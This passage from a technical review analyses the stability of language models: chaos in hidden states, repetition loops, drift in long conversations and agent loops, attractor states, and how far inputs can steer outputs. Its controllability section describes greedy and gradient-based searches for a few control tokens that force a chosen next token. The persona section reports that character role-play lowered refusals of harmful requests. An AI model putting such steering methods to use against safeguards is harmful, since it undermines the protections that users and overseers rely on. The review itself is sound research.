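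Normalization counteracts both by rescaling every vector to a standard length before each of these parts. This removes the portion of the change that points along the vector and divides the rest by the vector's size, so if earlier layers have enlarged the vector, the change shrinks in the same proportion. A residual connection then adds each part's output to its input, which carries the original change forward.

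Together these effects made a small change grow over the first few layers, level off in the middle of the network and shrink in the last layers. Doubling the initial change roughly doubled the change measured in the middle layers (the fitted exponent was 0.993). So the response inside the network is smooth and proportionate, and the jump comes from the choice of a token.

In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model, multiplying the worst cases of the layers greatly overstates how much the whole network stretches a small change. Farid's exponents imply that the whole stack stretches it by a factor of at most about 1,000 on typical prompts of 16 tokens, while the product of the separate layers' maxima is more than 10^13. The product is so much larger because the direction that one layer stretches most is usually not the direction that the next layer stretches most.

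### Attention has no global cap

Contraction requires a Lipschitz constant below 1. For standard self-attention the constant isn't even finite if inputs can be of any size, a result that *Chaos in reason* credits to Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih in 2021. A toy case shows why. Let three positions hold the single numbers r, −r and ε, with ε tiny, and let queries, keys and values all equal these numbers. The last position compares itself with all three and gets the scores εr, −εr and ε². The weights are then close to one third each, but tilt slightly toward r, and the output is approximately

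ε (1 + 2r²)/3.

Changing the input by ε therefore changes the output by ε when r is 1, by 67ε when r is 10, and by about 6,700ε when r is 100.

If the inputs have limited size, a cap exists. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, use one that Castin, Ablin and Peyré proved in 2024. For a single attention head whose weight matrices all have norm 1, n tokens and vectors no longer than r, it is

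√3 · √(r⁴(4n + 1) + n).

With 1,000 tokens, the cap is about 122 for r = 1 and about 11,000 for r = 10, both far above 1. Tomihari and Karakida prove that a normalization step divides the cap by the length of its input vectors. In their measurements on untrained attention with normalization, the actual stretching didn't grow with the number of tokens, so the cap is loose.

They also trained looped networks, which repeatedly apply one attention layer to its own output, to solve Sudoku puzzles. Versions with symmetric weights, a design meant to give the network a Lyapunov function, had negative exponents, meaning small changes died out, and solved fewer puzzles. The most accurate networks had exponents near zero, the largest about 0.1. Accuracy improved with a training penalty that limited amplification by pushing the stretching factors of the weight matrices toward 1. These networks lack some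 parts of a language model, including the rule that each position attends only to earlier ones.

### Repeating text over a chaotic state

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) feeds the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, back into the model instead of a single chosen token. Some recent reasoning methods do something similar. Jones keeps the prompt fixed and feeds back only the latest average, so the state in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct is a single vector of 896 numbers. Each state is a smooth function of the previous one, and the Lyapunov exponent is well defined.

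The loop either settles into a cycle or behaves chaotically, depending on two settings, the temperature T and the strength of a steering vector. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher temperature evens out the probabilities. The steering vector is a fixed vector added to the hidden states at a middle layer.

In one run of 2,000 steps, the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle throughout: "I", "!", "Yes", "heels", a double line break, "pee" and another double line break. The system itself never settled. Its exponent was 0.091 per step, so a small difference in the state doubled about every eight steps, and the probability of the final line break moved between 0.235 and 0.254 without ever repeating. The text did not show these changes because the line break always remained the most probable token. Along the same line of temperatures, Jones found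 182 chaotic settings among 1,400, and in 65 of them the text repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps.

The printed token is a readout of the model's state, and a readout can repeat perfectly while the state behind it never repeats. Chaos can't be hidden in quite this way during ordinary generation, because only the chosen token goes back into the model. Farid found that in the repetition loops of GPT-2 and Pythia, the hidden states also approach a cycle. The paired runs in the July experiment show a milder mismatch, printing identical text for a while even though their states differ.

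Jones also proves that the loop contracts if the temperature is high enough. The threshold is at least 2,700 at every steering strength sampled, whereas chaos in the unsteered runs ended at about 1.9. At a temperature of 2,700, a token whose logit is 30 higher than another's is only about 1% more probable, so the model draws almost evenly from its whole vocabulary. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees contraction only at temperatures too high for practical use.

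A second set of proofs covers useful temperatures. Using interval arithmetic, which computes with guaranteed ranges instead of rounded numbers, Jones proved that the loop has two attracting cycles under identical settings, one of two tokens and one of three. The proof uses the model's actual stored weights, which is rare for a stability result about a transformer. But it covers only starting states within 2^−681 of a point on the first cycle or 2^−700 of a point on the second. Both radii are smaller than 10^−200, while ordinary 64-bit arithmetic makes relative errors of about 10^−16. Simulated runs reach such cycles from much farther away, but the proof doesn't cover those starting states.

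### Which exponent is still unmeasured

Nobody has yet measured a robust exponent for ordinary generation, in which the model feeds back chosen tokens and the context grows. Jaca, Török and Benedek measured distances in ordinary generation but obtained no reliable exponent. Jones obtained exponents, but for a loop that feeds back averages and has a fixed window. Farid can therefore cite both studies as measurements of how nearby generations diverge and still write, in the same review, that the exponent of generation "has not been measured for language models".

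Doing so may require a new definition, because the finite-time formula relies on derivatives and a choice between tokens has no useful derivative. A small change in the logits either leaves the token unchanged or replaces it with a different one.

### Getting out of a repetition loop

In ordinary generation, repetition loops are the closest thing to a stable cycle. Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M each continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. For each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop.

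With random sampling, the model can leave the loop by drawing a different token. If the looping token's logit exceeds that of its only close rival by Δ, the chance of drawing the rival at low temperature is about

e^(−Δ/T).

Physicists use the same formula for a particle that thermal noise eventually knocks out of a well of depth Δ. As the gap widens, the well deepens. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap in a cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5, this reduces the chance of escape at the loop's weakest point from about one in three to one in 1,400.

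The gap eventually levels off, so no loop lasts forever under plain sampling. Whether a loop looks stable depends on how long one watches it. A typical GPT-2 loop has an even chance of surviving a single cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and the same chance of surviving 1,024 cycles at 0.40.

Farid then built three controllers for GPT-2 and, to judge them, counted a text as coherent if it was neither unusually repetitive for human writing nor unusually improbable under a second language model.

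| Controller | Exact loops | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the temperature when a loop starts | Down from 68% to 6% of texts at a base temperature of 0.3 | 94% still repetitive |
| Go back to the loop's first token and sample again | All removed at a temperature of 0.5 | 91% still repetitive |
| Adjust the temperature continuously, using measured repetition and surprise | Removed | 21% to 83% coherent |

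A constant temperature of 0.8 gave 82% coherent text, so even the feedback controller offered no real improvement. Farid attributes this to the fact that all three controllers act on the randomness of sampling, while the repeated sentences that trap the model remain in its context. The first two controllers also show the danger of choosing the wrong target. Exact repetition was easy to measure and suppress, but the text stayed bad after they suppressed it.

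### What this leaves of contraction

A proof that assumes contraction during generation must specify which distance shrinks. The distance between hidden states doesn't work in general, because the July experiment produced pairs of runs that start very close together and end far apart. Even one such pair refutes the assumption wherever it occurs. No fixed change of coordinates solves this, because the runs stay apart.

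A narrower claim holds for two runs that start from different prompts and always take the most probable token. If their outputs have matched so far, and the change in the prompt shifts the gap between the top token and each rival by less than the top token's lead, both runs choose the same next token. The texts stay identical as long as this condition holds at every step. The guarantee covers only one prompt and a limited number of tokens, and it ends at the first near-tie.

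A model can still reach the same answer when its wording changes, since many different texts lead to the same answer. Jones tested how often answers change under a disturbance that occurs in practice. A server processes several requests together, and how it groups them changes the order of the additions inside the model and therefore the rounding. On 256 school mathematics problems, regrouping changed 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers when the model always chose the most probable token. When averaged tokens were fed back into the model instead, regrouping changed 21% of its answers.

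Jones also tested three reasoning models that sample their tokens in the usual way. Regrouping changed between 10% and 22% of their answers, but it changed none in the 477 cases where the model finished both runs without hitting its length limit. Those cases were probably easier problems, and regrouping still changed 17% of one model's answers when the limit was longer, so the result doesn't establish that regrouping can't change the answer when a model finishes reasoning. Chaos didn't predict mistakes either. On two-digit multiplication, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts whose averaged-token loop was chaotic, but the difference disappeared once Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems.

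The meaning of a model's text can stay steady because the model is stuck. Farid gave 18 mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. At a temperature of 0.2, the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, though never in an exact loop, and it ran out of tokens on 13 of the 18 problems.

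## Do long conversations and agent loops settle down?

One time step is now a whole turn of conversation or one pass through an agent's loop. Two conversations that start almost identically can end very differently and both still serve the user, so a long conversation doesn't need contraction to stay useful. It does need a bound, meaning that some measure of how far the model has strayed from its task stays below a fixed level.

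### Drift measured against a reference model

The most direct evidence for such a bound comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*. They study context drift, the gradual departure of a model's replies from the user's original goal, and they measure it by comparison with GPT-4.1, which also receives that goal. At each turn both models see the same conversation so far. The drift D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their token probabilities, q for the tested model and p for GPT-4.1:

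D = q(1) ln[q(1)/p(1)] + q(2) ln[q(2)/p(2)] + …

D is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and large if the tested model assigns high probability to tokens that GPT-4.1 rates as improbable. If q gives two tokens 90% and 10% while p gives each of them 50%, D is about 0.37.

The proposed rule for how drift evolves is

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t),

where g is a systematic push or pull, η is noise no larger than ε, and δ is the effect of a correction, such as reminding the model of its goal. If g pulls large values back, D hovers around an equilibrium D*. With g(D) = −0.2(D − D*) and no corrections, this is the error system from the first section, with e = D − D* and the factor 0.8.

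Dongre and colleagues tested models on two kinds of task. In the first, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, an academic tone, 100 to 200 words), while the user asked for a more conversational style, then for a personal anecdote, and so on. The second used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, in which the tested models played airline and retail customers with fixed goals. In some of these runs, the models were reminded of the goal at turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 rated how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and profile, from 1 to 5.

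| Model playing the customer | Average D, no reminders | Average D, reminders | Judged fit, no reminders | Judged fit, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders cut the divergence D by 6% to 12%. Without them, D stayed in a fairly narrow band and sometimes fell slightly. Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift is an equilibrium that developers can control rather than an inevitable decay.

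### Checking the equilibrium

To look for a restoring force, they fitted a straight line to the change in D from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b D(t) + noise.

A negative slope b means that high values tend to fall, and the line crosses zero at the estimated equilibrium, −a/b. Each turn multiplies a deviation from equilibrium by 1 + b, so a factor of 0.8 corresponds to a slope of −0.2.

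| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Implied factor | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | no | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | no | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

All six slopes are negative, but values that don't affect each other also produce a negative slope. If someone rolls a die repeatedly and fits the same line, the slope comes out at about −1, because the next roll is usually lower after a six and higher after a one. The line also explains about half of the variance. Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1, and for two of those three the line explains 49.4% of the variance.

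In those cases, the divergence at one turn carried almost no information about the divergence at the next. The divergence could still be bounded, as dice rolls are, but this result doesn't show that anything pulls a drifting conversation back, and it can't rule out slow growth. Suppose D rises by 0.3 a turn on average while single readings scatter by about 4, roughly the scatter around the fitted lines for LLaMA 3.1 70B. Over eight turns, D would rise by only about 2, too little to see in that scatter, and the slope would still be close to −1. After 100 turns, D would be 30 higher.

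The sample is also very small. The rank correlations published with the slopes are all values that seven data points can produce, so each line was apparently fitted to just the seven changes between eight turns. In a series this short, even a random walk, which has no restoring force, usually gives a negative slope, because lower values tend to follow its highest point and higher values tend to follow its lowest.

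The last row of the table has a different problem. The fitted equation is stable only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which means a slope between −2 and 0. With a factor of −1.44, a deviation changes sign and grows by 44% at every turn, so a deviation of 1 grows to about 13 after seven turns. The conversations showed no such growing oscillation, and the factor was probably estimated poorly from too few points. Yet the paper's example of reminders lowering an equilibrium is the fall from 20.4 to 17.6, and the 17.6 comes from this unstable fit. For LLaMA 3.1 70B, the estimated equilibrium rises under reminders. The only remaining model is GPT-4.1, which is the reference model, so its divergence from its own distribution should be near zero. The paper gives that divergence as less than 0.05 in one place, about 0.7 in another and 1.8 in a third.

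The theoretical bound needs repair as well. With δ̄ for the average strength of the corrections, it reads

|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ).

Without corrections this is the familiar bound, and λ = 0.8 and ε = 1 again give 5. But if δ̄ is 2, the last term becomes −5, and after enough turns the bound would require an absolute value to be less than a negative number. A steady correction of 2 actually lowers the equilibrium by 2/0.2 = 10, and D can still stray by 5 on either side of the new level. The proof sketch starts from an inequality without the absolute value, where a negative term would cause no problem. It also assumes λ < 1, which doesn't follow from the stated conditions of a monotone g and bounded noise. For example, g(D) = 0.02 D is monotone but gives the unstable factor 1.02. Dongre and colleagues do call the bound illustrative, and they don't claim that it describes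 all models.

Two findings still hold. No model showed runaway growth, though there were too few turns to distinguish a growth factor of 0.99 per turn from one of 1.02. Reminders raised the judged fit by about 0.5 to 0.7 points, and developers can use that result even if they doubt that an equilibrium exists.

### Runs of a hundred steps and more

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, followed models for longer. They gave a model a real document and asked it to make a reversible edit, then undo it. For example, the model had to split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original. They chained ten of these round trips, for 20 interactions in all, and scored how much of the content remained intact, using a separate scoring program for each of 52 professional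 fields.

After 20 interactions, the average score was 80.9 out of 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 71.5 for GPT 5.4. Four models were also tested over 100 interactions. GPT 5.4, the strongest of these, scored 72.9 after 20 interactions in this experiment, 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100. The decline slowed, but none of the four models reached a plateau.

Nothing pulled the documents back toward the originals because every interaction was a fresh session, in which the model received only the current version. Once a figure is wrong, it stays wrong unless a later edit corrects it. In the error system this corresponds to a factor of 1, so errors add up. The slowdown is weak evidence of stability, because a score that can't fall below zero has to level off eventually. GPT 5 Nano had the flattest curve in the study and one of the worst results. Its score was down to 11.4 after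 ten interactions and fell only another 1.4 points over the next ten.

The disturbances don't look like small bounded noise either. About 80% of the total loss came from round trips that lost at least 10 points each, and 55% of the GPT 5.4 runs had at least one of these within 20 interactions. The average over hundreds of runs falls smoothly, so an equation fitted to it would miss that individual runs hold steady and then drop.

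These levels will probably change, since GPT-4o scored 14.7 on the same test and GPT 5.4 came out only 16 months later. Decay also doesn't occur in every long task, since 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss. *PASK* (2026) studied assistants that offer help unprompted, in conversations of up to 60 turns. It found that Gemini 3 Flash improved from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 in turns 9 to 12, while GPT-5 Mini declined from 86.7 to 70.3.

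A simple model helps to compare such results. Suppose that at each step an agent on track derails with probability p, and a derailed agent recovers with probability q. The share of derailed agents then approaches

p/(p + q).

If a working agent has a 2% chance of derailing at each step (p = 0.02) and a derailed agent has a 20% chance of recovering (q = 0.2), about 9% of agents are derailed in the long run. If the chance of recovery falls to 0.2% (q = 0.002), the long-run share rises to 91%, although after eight steps the shares are still only 8% and 15%. The share of derailed agents stabilizes in both cases, but whether it stabilizes at a low level depends on how easily agents recover. A reminder, a failed software test or an objection from the user can all raise q.

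The evidence on whether agents recover without help is discouraging. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly connected to the context window filling up.

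*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also reports that agents rarely recover after a first error. In tasks with up to 32 steps, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. Mittal concludes that collapse is mathematically certain over a long enough task, because a success rate of r per step gives r^H over H steps. This extrapolation is as fragile as the equilibrium was, because the formula sets q to zero and the paper's projections don't follow from the formula. The measured average of r = 0.61 would give a 2% chance of success over eight steps, but the paper projects 42%. Most of the tested models are also old.

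### Loops that feed on their own text

Settling is clearest in loops with no user or tools, where a model repeatedly transforms its own last output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier, rather than drifting further and further from the original. For example, a sentence about the filibuster began with "In this way" in round 7, "In this manner" in round 8 and "In this way" again in round 9, while "safeguard" became "protection" and then "safeguard" again.

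They score this pattern as one minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, which means the cycles are only approximate. The researchers argue that the cycles arise because paraphrasing is reversible, which makes the previous text a good paraphrase of the current one, and because the model tends to return to wordings to which it assigns high probability. Repeated translation back and forth produced the same pattern.

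The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the prompt, switched between models or raised the temperature. Swapping words in 5% of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required a paraphrase different from both, its outputs fell into a cycle of three. The pattern persisted partly because the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidate paraphrases at each round. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

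A two-step cycle is stable in the everyday sense, but it is incompatible with contraction, because a contracting loop would end at a single text. If text A becomes B and B becomes A, one step turns the pair (A, B) into (B, A), so the distance between them stays the same however it is measured. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026), a paper on models that refine an internal state in a loop, distinguishes whether a resting point exists from whether the system converges to it. For example, the rule that turns x into −x has a resting point at 0, but every other starting point alternates forever.

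Whether a loop settles down depends on the instruction as much as the model. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) reports two 50-step loops that used the same 8-billion-parameter model and started from the same sentence about the power of music. In the first loop, the prompt was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its meaning. Similarity between successive sentences stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, on a scale adjusted to human judgments, and from step 21 on the sentences formed one persistent cluster. In the second loop, the prompt was to summarize the text and then negate it abstractly. Similarity between successive sentences fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, and no cluster formed.

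Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory and unbounded, but these labels describe observed patterns, and Tacheny disclaims formal guarantees. Contraction means that the distance between runs shrinks, and each loop ran only once, so there were no two runs to compare. The embeddings all have length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart, and nothing measured this way can be unbounded. The first loop could also have been cycling, because an alternation between "safeguard" and "protection" would probably appear as a single tight cluster in the embeddings.

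Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, let GPT-4o-mini continue its own text for 30 steps and sorted the endings into clusters. About 35% of the time, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters, purely because of random sampling. The effect of inserted text depended on whether the software kept the whole history, kept only the latest part or overwrote it at each step. A stability result for one of these memory rules therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even with the same model.

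### A proof that the loop stops

In many agent systems, a writer drafts an answer and a critic asks for changes, in a loop that ends after a fixed number of rounds. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) wanted to stop sooner, once the drafts no longer change in meaning. Shrivastava withdrew the project's earlier claim that the loop is a contraction with a unique fixed point, because nobody has shown that a language model's Lipschitz constant is below 1 and the same request can return different text each time.

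The theorem that replaced it guarantees that the loop halts after at most T rounds, where T is a number the developer sets. The software counts the rounds and stops when the count reaches T, regardless of the other signals. The number of rounds left is in effect a Lyapunov function, because it falls by one at every step and can't go below zero. The proof holds for any model and any drafts, even malicious ones, because it depends only on a few lines of ordinary code. For the same reason, it provides no information about the drafts.

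The convergence of the drafts was treated as a conjecture and tested on 60 questions that require combining facts from several passages. The distance between successive drafts shrank on average, but it shrank steadily in only about 5% of the runs. Stopping after two small changes in a row used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality.

But the drafts didn't get better as they settled. The first draft scored 0.700 on average and the sixth 0.670, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the best draft for each question in hindsight would have scored 0.785, and no stopping rule came near that. In one run, the answer to a yes-or-no question about plant names grew from 16 words to 162 while the change between drafts fell to 0.007. The questions have short answers, so revision has little to improve, and an 8-billion-parameter model wrote, criticized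 and graded the drafts. Revision might help more on longer writing tasks.

### Where loops settle

When two copies of the same model talk to each other, they tend to drift toward a style particular to that model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. All debates on a topic began with the same neutral statement, but by the end each model had moved to its own region of embedding space, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated. Claude Haiku increasingly commented on the conversation itself. When different models debated, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each talked to itself, and some models influenced their partners much more than others. The researchers subtracted each topic's average from the embeddings, so these regions reflect style and don't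 show that the models forgot the topic.

A conversation can be very stable by most measures of change from turn to turn and still reach a useless endpoint. Ko and Geiping cite the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic found in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of these conversations, philosophical discussion gave way to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and a tiny vocabulary.

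In conversations with a user, models often settle back into their default behavior. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned seven models the roles of fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and continued the dialogues for more than 100 rounds. The models' answers gradually became more like those they gave without a role, even though the dialogues never filled the context window. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), 100-turn conversations began with an instruction to favor or oppose benevolence, and its effect similarly faded toward neutral. But in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), conversations about therapy and philosophy often moved models away from their usual assistant character, while coding conversations stayed stable.

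If a user wants a tutor to keep asking questions instead of giving answers, a return to the model's default behavior is a failure, however smoothly it happens. A bound on the distance from default behavior would count it as a success. The return to default can also be desirable. At the start of the dialogues, models playing characters refused harmful requests less often than the same models without a role, and their refusals rose back to the normal level as the characters faded.

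## How far can the input alone move a model?

Reminders raised the judged fit in the drift experiments, and an instruction to play HAL 9000 wore off over a hundred rounds. Reminders and instructions are both inputs, and holding a model near a target requires knowing which outputs such inputs can produce.

### Reachable and controllable

The reachable set contains every output that some permitted input can produce from a given starting state. A system is controllable if every output is reachable from every starting state. Take the error system again, with a control input u in place of the disturbance:

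e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + u(t), with |u(t)| ≤ 1.

Starting from zero, the error can reach any value between −1 and 1 in one step and any value between −1.8 and 1.8 in two. With more steps it can get arbitrarily close to 5, by the same series that gave the ultimate bound. No sequence of inputs can take it from zero to 6, so the system isn't controllable.

The ultimate bound describes the reachable set of the disturbance, which is the set of states the disturbance can drive the system into. An engineer wants that set to be small and the reachable set of the controls to be large. In an aircraft, controls and disturbances enter separately, but a language model receives both as text in its context.

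A model sampling at a high enough temperature can produce any string of tokens, though nearly all strings are gibberish and have a vanishingly small probability. Soatto and colleagues, who defined controllability for language models in 2023, therefore restricted the state space to "meaningful sentences", meaning whatever one can assemble from fragments of text on the Internet. They also required that the right input lead to the target almost certainly.

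Soatto and colleagues then proved two conditions for controlling the last few tokens of a conversation in which user and model take turns. The necessary condition is that, with the latest tokens fixed, one can produce any desired next output by choosing the older ones. The much stronger sufficient condition is that changing one particular token, with all others fixed, produces every possible next output exactly once. Real models don't meet this condition for tokens, since many different hidden tokens led GPT-2 to the same text in the observability experiment. Soatto and colleagues instead assume a one-to-one correspondence between meanings, which they call the most fragile element of their analysis and consider too resource-intensive to test. They left stability for later work.

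It is easier to prove that some input produces a given output if the vectors at the model's input can be set directly. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) shows that, for a standard transformer, such an input exists for every output. Each part of the network computes x + b(x), where b is continuous and never exceeds some size M because normalization limits its input. In one dimension, x + b(x) is below a target y at x = y − M − 1 and above it at x = y + M + 1, so it must equal y somewhere in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to any number of dimensions. Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that GPT-2's last layer turns into a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training.

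But a user can type only actual tokens, and the model then writes its reply one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorem doesn't cover this case. The theorem also gives no efficient way to find the input.

### Forcing a single token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied inputs made of real tokens. They put up to k control tokens in front of a fixed text and took the model's most probable next token as its output. A target token is reachable if some string of control tokens makes it the most probable next token. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of texts and targets if at most a fraction ε of the targets is unreachable with up to k control tokens.

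Bhargava and colleagues took the fixed texts from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used a greedy search to find up to three control tokens. For four to ten, they used the network's gradients to propose replacements, which requires access to the model's weights. The results for Falcon-7b, which has 7 billion parameters, were as follows.

| Target token | Reached with at most 10 control tokens |
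|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest | 89% |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% |

The first row is based on 5,000 texts of 8 to 32 tokens each, and the second on only 25 texts. Llama-7b and Falcon-40b also reached at least 97% on the first kind of target and 85% on the second.

For targets drawn from the whole ranking, the search succeeded 46% of the time, which doesn't show that a few tokens can force any next token. The figure is a lower bound, because a suitable string may exist even when the search fails to find one. Among the targets the search did reach, the model's original ranking had almost no relation to the number of control tokens needed. Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable with four control tokens or fewer, so a low initial probability doesn't make a token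 unreachable.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction, for a single attention layer. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average, partly over the fixed text and partly over the control tokens. If the fixed text alone gives an output that points away from the target, the control tokens have to cancel the part perpendicular to the target. They can't do so if that part is longer than kγ, where

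γ = e^α · σ · M / g.

Here M is the maximum length of a control vector, σ is the largest factor by which the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector, g is the total attention weight on the fixed text before normalization, and α is the highest possible attention score for a control token. With α = 1, σM = 1 and g = 100, γ is about 0.027, so canceling a perpendicular part of length 0.5 takes at least 19 control tokens.

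In a large model, the bound will usually be too loose to rule anything out. If the vectors have 4,096 entries, normalization gives them a length of about 64. With keys of 128 entries and matrices that don't stretch vectors, α is 64 · 64/√128, or about 362, and e^362 is roughly 10^157. No real output is far enough from its target for the theorem to apply unless the scores within the fixed text come close to the same worst case.

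Nosrati and colleagues present the experiments as a lower bound on the reachable set and the theorem as an upper bound. But the bounds apply to different sets, because the experiments concern the next token of a whole model and the theorem concerns the output vectors of a single layer.

### Estimating a reachable set by sampling

People rarely want to force one particular token. They want a reply that is short, or formal, or polite. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, developed a method for such properties. They describe a dialogue as a control process in which one step is one turn:

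x(t) = φ(x(t−1), …, x(0); u(t−1), …, u(0)),  y(t) = h(x(t)).

The opening text is x(0), each later x is a reply from the model, and each u is an input from the user. The readout h can be, for example, the reply's length or a classifier's formality score. The method doesn't require knowing φ, so it works for any model, including those that generate images.

A formality score can be any number between 0 and 1, but a model can write only countably many replies, so perhaps no reply scores exactly 0.3333. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept an error of γ and divide the range into N bins of that width. With γ = 0.1 there are ten bins. They then draw m input sequences at random, run each dialogue to turn t, and record where the scores fall. The number of dialogues must satisfy

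m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1−p)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample then includes every bin that a random input sequence hits with probability p or more. One dialogue misses such a bin with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent dialogues all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the second term.

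With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ln(0.005)/ln(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 dialogues suffice. Cheng and colleagues checked this case on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution. Over 200 repetitions, samples of 104 dialogues met the required 95%, and about 40 would have been enough.

The number of dialogues needed depends mainly on p. For p = 0.001, the same ten bins need 5,296 dialogues. The paper's own example is a test of whether prompts can set a toxicity score anywhere from 0 to 0.4. It uses eight bins at p = 0.001 and gives 2,204 dialogues, but the formula requires 5,073. The smaller figure seems to come from a base-10 logarithm. With 2,204 dialogues, the proof guarantees only 12% confidence instead of 95%.

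To estimate controllability, Cheng and colleagues repeat the procedure from k random openings and keep only the bins reached from all of them. They want to identify the α-controllable set, the bins reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings. Their bound is

k ≥ ln(ε δ) / ln(1−α),

where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include. They set α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 and aim for 95% confidence overall. If we divide the permitted 5% evenly between the two sources of error, this takes 64 openings with 198 dialogues each.

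A bin that survives this procedure is very probably reachable from most openings, but failure from a single opening is enough to eliminate a bin. If a bin is reachable from 95% of openings and never hit from the rest, it survives 64 openings with probability 0.95^64, or about 4%, even though it belongs to the set the method is meant to find. Cheng and colleagues incorrectly state that their estimate never omits such a bin. Full coverage in their experiments is therefore strong evidence of controllability, but partial coverage is only weak evidence against it.

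### What ordinary requests achieved

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for a story with a randomly chosen percentage of formality. After each reply, the user message gave the measured and requested formality, for up to five turns. Some runs began with the request alone and others with five example sentences at different levels of formality.

Two models covered the whole range within five turns when given examples, but none did without them. The table gives the share of the range that was controllable with examples, and the results of three simpler tasks.

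| Task, with five examples and up to five turns | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0% to 100% | part | all | all |
| An odd or an even number | part | all | part |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Success on one task evidently doesn't predict success on another. Qwen3-4B handled formality and parity perfectly, but when asked for long words it produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". Larger models did better, though without examples even a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

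The word-length figures need more caution than the others. A tolerance of 0.1 letters divides the range from 2 to 10 into 80 bins, and at most 20 of them can each have a probability of 5% or more. Since Cheng and colleagues used p = 0.05 throughout, their theorem can't support a negative conclusion about most of this range, even for a model that obeyed every request.

A model may be able to produce a full range of outputs without reliably producing the one requested. Two image models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range of color saturation, but the saturation of their images had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the percentage in the prompt. A designer could search the sampled prompts for one that happened to give the right saturation, but could not reliably get it by requesting that percentage. If a model samples its replies at random, a bin of outputs can also count as reached by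 chance alone.

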